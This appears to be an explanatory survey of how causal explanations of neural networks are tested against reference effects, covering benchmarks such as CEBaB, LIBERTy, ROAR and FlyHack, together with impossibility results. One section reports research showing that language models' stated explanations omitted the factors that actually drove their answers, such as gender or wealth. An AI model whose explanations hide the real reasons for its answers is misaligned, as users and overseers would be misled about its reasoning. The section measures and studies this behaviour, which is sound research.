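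Missing arrows are sometimes harmless. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) simulates traffic in which signals affect cars and pedestrians. Leaving out an effect of signals on pedestrians hardly changed the model's accuracy, but leaving out one on cars reduced it significantly. AHCE can work with a partial graph, but it misses any indirect effect that runs through a missing arrow.

Unnecessary arrows seem to do less damage than missing or reversed ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* corrupted between a quarter and three quarters of the arrows in its graphs. Removing or reversing true arrows made its attributions worse, while adding false ones made little difference. This makes sense because training can set the strength of an unnecessary arrow close to zero but can't add a missing one. So when experts know which of two inputs comes first but are unsure whether it affects the other,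 including the arrow is usually safer.

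## How can a causal explanation be tested against known effects?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew what mattered to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Testing an explanation therefore requires a reference effect, computed without the method under test. Agreement between two explanation methods isn't enough, because both could make the same mistake. Agreement with an expert isn't enough either, because the network may not work the way the expert expects. CREDO's errors on real data have a similar weakness, because some of the target curves were selected through its own tuning.

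### Known equations

Simulating the data is the easiest way to get a reference effect, because whoever writes the equations can compute every effect. But these equations give effects on the outcome Y, while an explanation is about the network's output Ŷ.

Suppose Y = 2x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are so correlated that a network trained on a small sample learns Ŷ = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. An explanation that reports effects of 1.5 and 1.5 describes this network correctly, but differs from the true effects by 0.5 for each input. An explanation that reports 2 and 1 would have no error by this measure, even though it is wrong about the network.

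*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses studies that test explanations against known effects. They train a model on data from a known function and expect explanations to match the function's weights. In one example, a small neural network doesn't match the supposedly true importance scores, so a mismatch between an explanation and those scores could come from the network or from the explanation.

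*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. Effects on Y are the right reference for testing whether a network has learned the truth, and Kancheti and colleagues use them this way in their simulated grape data. Testing whether a method explains a network correctly requires effects on Ŷ.

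One solution is to build the network by hand. *AttributionLab* (2023) and *XAI-Units* (2025) both recommend this, because a trained network may not use the features that generated the data. The made-up BMI network from the earlier sections is an example, since we can work out its effects on paper. A method that gets such a network wrong is faulty, but passing this test doesn't show that it will work on a trained network, which is usually much larger and messier.

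Another solution is to take the fitted model out of the test. *Causal Integrated Gradients* does this in its main benchmark by computing attributions from the true equations of random causal models. Georgiades and Varnava instead keep a fitted model. Their simulation has three possible actions, and they compute the exact outcome for all eight combinations, then compare the exact credits with credits from a random forest fitted to simulated records. The exact credits are the right reference because the method is supposed to explain Y, but the test can't show how much of the error comes from the forest.

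### Trying every intervention

In a small enough model, one can measure reference effects on Ŷ by brute force. *FlyHack* (2026) does this for a visual model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. It replaces the signal on each of 604 connections, one at a time, and measures how the output changes. It repeats this for ten versions of the model and two behaviours, then uses the results to score two faster methods, Integrated Gradients and edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates each effect from a single gradient.

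Both methods generally ranked the important connections highly, whatever value the reference test substituted for the original signal. But the sizes of each method's estimates were meaningful only when the test used the replacement that the method assumed.

The rankings also missed many of the top connections. One comparison covered 20 combinations of model and behaviour, each with a true top 20, for a total of 400 connections. Integrated Gradients missed 127 of these (about 32%) even in its top 40s, and EAP missed 72 (18%). Inhibitory connections, which reduce activity, were not noticeably more common among the misses than in the true top 20s as a whole.

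Like any test of one unit at a time, this one can miss connections that substitute for each other, and testing every combination would take 2⁶⁰⁴ runs.

### Measuring the distance

There are several ways to measure how close an explanation is to its reference, and they can disagree. Three common scores compare a whole effect curve with the true one:

| Score | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
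| Root mean square error | squares the gap at each point, averages the squares and takes the square root | a large gap at a few points |
| Fréchet distance | finds the shortest leash that can join two walkers, one on each curve | whether a large gap is typical or rare |
| Correlation | checks whether the curves rise and fall together in proportion | differences in scale and level |

One score isn't enough to compare an estimated curve with the true one. In the grape data, the ordinary network's curve for acidity correlated almost perfectly with the true curve but had a large root mean square error because its scale was wrong.

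For concepts in a text, the reference is usually the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), the change in a model's output when one concept in one text changes. A classifier has one output per class, so this effect is a list of numbers. Abraham and colleagues compare the estimated list with the reference list in three ways. Suppose better service changes a model's probabilities for "bad review" and "good review" by −0.3 and +0.3:

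| Estimated effect | Cosine distance (direction only) | L2 distance (direction and size) | Norm difference (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| +0.3, −0.3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0 |

The ICaCE error distance is one of these distances averaged over many texts and concept changes. Gat and colleagues also report the mean of all three.

They also propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. An explanation should give one concept change a larger effect than another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) turn this into a score in *LIBERTy*. For each text and each pair of concept changes, they compute the share of classes for which the explanation ranks the two effects in the same order as the reference. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

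An explanation can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. Here are two explanations of a made-up model that scores job applicants:

| Concept | Reference effect | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Education | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Root mean square error | | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

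Explanation A estimates the sizes of the effects much more accurately, but it wrongly ranks gender above education. Explanation B doubles every effect but ranks them all correctly. A company should use A to find out whether gender changes an applicant's score by more than 0.25, and B to find out whether gender matters more than education.

### Texts that people rewrote

Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews, and the resulting dataset, CEBaB, provides reference effects for text models. Two versions of a review that differ in only one aspect form a pair, and running a model on both gives the effect of that aspect on Ŷ. CEBaB has about 9,800 such pairs, with counts per aspect ranging from roughly 3,500 for food to 1,600 for noise. Five people checked each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

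Abraham and colleagues trained four types of model to predict star ratings, using only one version of each review so that the models couldn't learn the effects from the pairs. They tested six published explanation methods against the simple matching baseline, which looks for another review with the desired aspects. In the main results, for BERT, no method clearly beat matching. Only two others achieved the best result on any distance measure: iterative nullspace projection, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation, and S-Learner, a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concepts in a review.

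The comparison somewhat favored Matching and S-Learner. Both were given predicted labels for all four aspects and the change to estimate, while four of the other five methods were given neither.

Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that using language models to rewrite the reviews gave about half the error of simple matching. Their tests covered 24 concept changes and five models, including two versions of Llama 2. The best rewriter was T5, which they had trained on CEBaB's human edits. It did better than ChatGPT, a larger model.

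Averaging over ten substitute texts instead of using one reduced the error of every method. For reviews chosen at random from those with the desired value of the concept, the error fell from 0.66 to 0.54, almost as low as the best matching method with a single match (0.52). So a lot of the error in matching comes from the peculiarities of the single review chosen. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* instead trains a second network to imitate the explained model's response to a changed concept. This requires a new network for every model explained.

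### Texts from a known causal model

A human rewrite is only a guess at what the same diner would have written after a different meal. To avoid the guesswork, Toker and colleagues generate both texts from an SCM:

1. The program draws values for at least eight concepts from equations. In the data on job applicants, for example, gender affects the applicant's quality rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience.
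2. It picks a persona, such as a set of hobbies and motives, and a template based on the structure of a real text.
3. GPT-4o writes a text from the concepts, persona and template, with its random choice of words switched off.
4. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recomputes every concept downstream of it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

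The noise terms in the equations also stay the same, so only the intervention can make the two texts differ.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | a nurse's risk of experiencing violence, from an interview | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | a disease, from a post on a medical forum | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | an applicant's quality, from a personal statement | 998 | 313 |

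They tested explanations of five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 had training on the simulated data, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o did not. The table shows average results for explanations of individual predictions:

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained to predict Y | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
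| Matching on predicted concepts (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of sentences | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untuned language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting had performed best on CEBaB, but here it did worse than every kind of matching, and its rankings were no better than guesses. Toker and colleagues argue that methods score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, which language models are good at, especially with short texts. T5 had learned from those editors and did well, which fits this explanation.

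But the two benchmarks also differ in how much information a rewriter needs. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender also changes their education by an amount that depends on the equations. The prompt specifies which concepts to keep fixed and which may change, but not by how much. Matching uses texts from the simulation, where education already follows the equations. So rewriting may have done badly partly because the rewriter had too little information about the simulated world, rather than because rewriting is a poor way to study a network.

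The winning method may also have had an advantage with DeBERTa, where its error was 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. It finds matches using a network that was trained on the same task as DeBERTa and probably had the same design, so the two may have represented texts in very similar ways.

Since the SCM also generates Y, one can compare a model's effects with the true ones. These are the average total changes in the class probabilities in the data on workplace violence:

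| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on Y | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Effect on Ŷ, Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Effect on Ŷ, DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Effect on Ŷ, GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

A perfect explanation of GPT-4o would give 0.72 as the effect of race, but comparing it with the true effect on Y would wrongly count this as an error of 0.24. Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is not very sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because its developers trained it to be less biased. That fits the results for gender and age, but GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than the other four models.

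### Deleting inputs and retraining

A common test for image classifiers deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls, without using any reference effects. But accuracy may also fall just because the classifier has never seen images damaged this way.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large this problem is with ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photos was still there.

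The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch. The method scores well if the new networks are inaccurate. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy versions of such explanations, did much better than random deletion.

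Retraining solves one problem, but it means that ROAR measures how much information about Y remains in the images, rather than how the original network's Ŷ depends on the deleted pixels. Suppose two input bits always equal the outcome, and a network uses only the first bit. A correct explanation ranks the first bit highest. If we delete that bit and retrain, the new network can use the second bit and still be right every time, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant inputs are gone, so they delete different shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%.

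*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR also favours explanations that highlight compact areas. Blurring the maps of pixel importance before deleting any pixels improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a newer variant of the test called ROAD. The scores improved even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the classifier.

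They also compared two ways of deleting pixels that ignore the classifier completely. These are the accuracies after retraining on photos of birds:

| Share deleted | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing bird. ROAR therefore scores the random rectangle far higher as an explanation than the random pixels, although neither contains information about the classifier. This bias may explain some of the 2018 results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

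### Checking a language model's account of its answer

Researchers can also test a language model's verbal explanations of its answers against measured effects. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

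To measure this more generally, they compute two numbers for each concept in a question:

- **Causal effect:** how much the distribution of the model's answers changes when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Implied effect:** the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.

The causal concept faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between how much each concept affects the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it. GPT-4o lists the concepts, rewrites the questions to change or remove each one, and checks which concepts the explanations cite. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate of a concept's effect, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

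They tested three models, all released by mid-2024, on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

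The oldest model had the highest scores on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain.

The results for single questions are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, where the low-income man is asking for help with the measurements. The model has to answer which man is generally incompetent, or that this can't be determined.

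| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected the answers a lot. Its score for this question was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never cited wealth either, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a serious omission.

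Both models almost always answered that they couldn't tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. They suggest that safety training made the models avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity, a reason the models' explanations left out.

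In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32) but never appeared in its explanations. Vital signs appeared in every explanation but had an effect of only 0.07.

The correlation means little when the effects hardly differ. In the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so the score of 0.45 depends on tiny differences and on information from the other questions. Matton and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in its part of the test, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a question gives both a patient's diagnosis and the drug for it, removing one may not change the answer, because the model can infer it from the other.

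## Why can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

Suppose a network predicts lung disease from X-rays, and some hospitals print a watermark on their X-rays. A doctor expects an explanation to highlight the lungs. If it highlights the watermark instead, the network may be using the watermark, or the explanation may be wrong. The doctor can't tell which by looking at the highlighted image.

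Made-up numbers show how poorly agreement with the doctor works as a test. Of 1,000 such networks, 900 use the lungs and 100 use the watermark, and the explanation method correctly identifies what a network uses 80% of the time:

| | Explanation highlights the lungs | Explanation highlights the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the lungs | 720 | 180 |
| Network uses the watermark | 20 | 80 |

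The doctor would find 260 explanations surprising, but in 180 of those cases the network is fine. Another 20 networks use the watermark but have explanations that look right. A method that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray would always match the doctor's expectations and reveal none of the 100 bad networks. Plausibility (agreement with what people expect) is therefore a poor substitute for faithfulness (agreement with what the network does). The attributions for the 2019 flight data have the same weakness, because the main evidence for them was that they fitted an official report. A better test for the X-rays is to erase the watermark and run the network again.

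Similarity inside a network can also mislead. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a language model answers directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. The two sets overlapped considerably in all five models. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other features, so the shared features do affect the answer. But the degree of overlap hardly predicted the size of this drop. Above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median drop only from about 50% to 54%.

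### Networks trained to look right

An expert who supplies a prior and then inspects the trained network will usually find that its effects look right, because training pushed them towards the prior. CREDO matched several different curves for the effect of cholesterol, at most one of which could be true. Some held-out checks are more useful than others here:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
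|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new records from the same population | a prior that makes predictions worse | a false prior that fits a confounded association |
| Effects at values and combinations the penalty never covered | a network that breaks the prior away from the training records | a false prior |
| Effects the expert knows but withheld from training | errors that the prior didn't correct | errors in effects nobody knows |
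| Results of an experiment on the real input | a false prior | effects outside the range of the experiment |

Withholding a known effect for testing takes little effort, and it would reveal the error in the salary example. Training with the correct prior for education left the network with an effect of 1.5 for seniority, when the true effect is 1. An expert who checked only education would find no error, but one who also knew the effect of seniority and had withheld it would find that the network's effect was 50% too large. The withheld effect must come from a source other than the training data, since an estimate from those data could contain the same confounding.

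### Interventions that ask different questions

Running the network under an intervention doesn't rely on anyone's expectations, but the result depends on which intervention is used. In the earlier BMI example, a hidden unit had an effect of −4 when its value was replaced with zero and +2 when it was replaced with its average. The choice of intervention can also change which component looks most important.

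Suppose a network adds two signals to judge whether an object is moving right. Signal A is always 5. Signal B is +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and the two directions are equally common. For an object moving right, three interventions change the output as follows:

| Signal | Set to zero | Set to its average | Set to its value for leftward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | 0 |
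| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Setting A to zero has the largest effect in the table, although A carries no information about direction. Zeroing measures how much the output depends on having the signal at all. Replacing A with its average measures how much the output depends on A's difference from its usual value, and replacing it with its value from another example measures the effect of the difference in A between the two examples.

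*FlyHack* shows how much this matters in a trained network. It tested the 604 connections of a fruit fly model, each a whole class of links from one type of cell to another. The tests replaced a connection's signal with zero, an average signal from other films, or the signal from another film, frame by frame. Integrated Gradients and edge attribution patching (EAP) each had a version designed for each replacement.

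In the table, the rank correlation compares the order of all 604 estimated effects with the order of the measured effects. AUROC is the probability that a connection in the true top 20 gets a higher score than one outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over ten versions of the model and two behaviours.

| Method | Replacement the method assumes | Replacement in the test | Rank correlation | AUROC |
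|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.89 | 0.927 |
| EAP | zero | average | 0.13 | 0.933 |
| EAP | average | average | 0.87 | 0.970 |
| Integrated Gradients | zero | zero | 0.70 | 0.936 |
| Integrated Gradients | zero | average | 0.06 | 0.918 |
| Integrated Gradients | average | average | 0.48 | 0.947 |

The mismatch removes almost all the agreement about how the effects compare with one another, but AUROC alone barely shows this. For EAP, the correlation among the 100 or so most important connections also rose from 0.13 to 0.78 once the method matched the test, so the disagreement isn't just noise among connections that do nothing.

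A circuit can pass a test because the averages that replace the other connections still carry information about the film. In 16 of 20 cases, a search that used averages from the same film found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But only 3 of these 16 circuits contained any path from the model's light-sensing cells to its output. The other 13 relied on the information in the averages. When the other connections were set to zero instead, no search succeeded within 60 connections. *FlyHack* therefore takes its averages from other films.

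### Explaining a stand-in

A test can also measure effects on a different model from the one the attributions explain. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) studies how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, represents the sentiment of film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's internal state as 32,768 features, then trained two simple classifiers (probes) to predict sentiment from these features, one linear and one with a small hidden layer. They computed attributions for the probes using Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and a plain gradient method.

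To get reference effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. These are the correlations for the 116 features that were active often enough and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe:

| Probe and method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
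| Linear: the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer: Shapley values | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer: Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer: plain gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the probe with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about GPT-2. Only four of the 11 distinct correlations tested in this comparison remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

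The Shapley values were right about the linear probe, because the calculation was exact. The weak correlations must therefore come from a difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses, or from the choice of intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2 because that is the system people want to understand. Their result is a good reason not to present an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model.

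Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences in each of two ways, by adding a clause with a clear sentiment or by deleting the only sentiment word. Shapley values identified the features that changed with an AUROC of 0.79 after additions but only 0.52 after deletions, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler possible reason is that the deleted word's features are no longer active in the edited sentence, so little can be attributed to them. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so a null result is weak evidence that the feature never matters.

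### Questions an attribution can't answer

Someone may be unable to answer their question from an attribution even if it is computed correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus a reference output, such as the average over a reference population. It is linear in the paper's sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

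With one input, completeness alone determines the attribution:

attribution = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, and someone who earns 50,000 wants to know whether earning a little more would help. Here are four possible networks:

| Network | Average score | Score at 49,000 | Score at 50,000 | Score at 51,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 59 | 60 | 61 | +20 |
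| B | 40 | 61 | 60 | 59 | +20 |
| C | 80 | 59 | 60 | 61 | −20 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 0 |

Networks A and B give income the same attribution, but earning more helps under A and hurts under B. A and C respond identically to income near 50,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. D gives income an attribution of zero even though its score depends on income. This is possible because the average depends on the scores of people with very different incomes, and a flexible network can give those people any scores without changing how it responds to income near 50,000.

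Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with many inputs too, some network can combine any given attribution with any given behaviour near a case. This requires that the family of networks can represent simple piecewise linear functions and that the reference population extends beyond the neighbourhood of the case. If someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input, their worst-case chance of being right for a rising network and their worst-case chance for a falling one add up to at most 1, the same total as flipping a coin.

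Failures are common even in a very simple family of functions, although this result is about the worst case and training doesn't seek out worst-case networks. Suppose f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and we want to explain the output at x = 1. If the reference population has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

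Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tables of data and three collections of images. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input, in both cases for changes of up to 10% of the input's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance accuracy in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tables, but no method worked well on images, where each input was a single pixel.

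None of this makes the attribution of +20 false. It correctly states how far the applicant's score is above average. Other questions also remain answerable:

- **Does the network depend on this input at all?** A nonzero value from Integrated Gradients or the marginal Shapley rule shows that it does somewhere, though a value of zero doesn't show the opposite.
- **What would a tiny change do?** The gradient answers this directly.
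- **What would a specific larger change do?** Anyone with access to the network can make the change and run it.

Testing a network by running it can take many runs when many inputs can change together. For 10 pixels and a network whose output changes no faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

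With a single input, an ACE is an attribution of this kind, so the applicant can't use its sign at 50,000 to decide what to do either. To decide, the applicant can use the whole ACE curve, because it also includes the values at 49,000 and 51,000.

### Several accounts of the same network

Some explanations describe the algorithm a network runs, rather than assigning a number to each input. Exclusive-or, for example, can be computed as "either bit is 1, but not both", or as "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". To test whether a network runs the first algorithm, a researcher matches some of its units to the intermediate value "both bits are 1". The researcher then runs the network on (1, 0), copies in those units' values from a run on (1, 1), and checks that the output changes from 1 to 0, as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such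 tests in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the tests. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, using two hidden layers of three units each so that the network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that compute the function perfectly on their own, and each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both fitted, and they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy.

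Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but still left more than one explanation.

Many explanations might fit exclusive-or simply because it has only four different inputs, so Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who believes it does should show why.

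The effect of any particular intervention is still a fact about the network, but people can infer more than one algorithm from a collection of such effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented.

### How much freedom the mapping should have

In larger networks, a variable of the algorithm rarely corresponds to particular units, so researchers train a mapping that converts a layer's values into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert the result back, and run the rest of the network. The mapping must be reversible, but the definition doesn't limit its complexity.

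*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Its main further assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from a layer, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the layer to values that make the network give that answer, so the mapping performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

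This also happened in practice, on a task of completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Complicated mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also fitted a sensible algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings. With linear mappings, accuracy followed the language model's progress during training much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly. Otherwise, they suggest weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they admit that nobody has a principled way to do so.

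*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear mappings can also mislead. A small version of its example has two hidden units. Unit g records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman), but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit n determines the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if positive. n is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman".

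We can also describe the same layer by the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. For the man, u is −1 and v is 0. If we copy u = 1 from the sentence about the woman and keep v at 0, then n = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. This makes gender appear to control the verb, but setting g to 1 and leaving n alone would not change the verb. The network doesn't use g, but changing u while holding v fixed also changes n, which it does use.

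In a real language model, Pythia-1B, training a linear mapping produced the same false link between gender and the verb. Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a more worrying case. The model may plausibly store whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and copying two dimensions found with a linear mapping did produce such changes. But removing those dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently doesn't need them much, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

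Removal is therefore a useful extra check for a feature that passes the copying test. Sutter and colleagues also moved inputs to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produces the corresponding output. Inputs for the false features differed along one direction, while the output changed along a perpendicular direction.

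Testing a mapping on unfamiliar inputs also helps. In the sentence-completion task, complicated mappings trained with one set of names failed on new names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which defends this way of explaining networks, likewise argues that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored together with generalization and prediction.

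Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify any part it leaves out.

They also consider accepting several accounts, provided that each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. This seems reasonable when the accounts predict the same result for every intervention that someone might actually make. In the two-unit example, the accounts predict different results when g alone is changed, and running the network once with that change would show which account is wrong.
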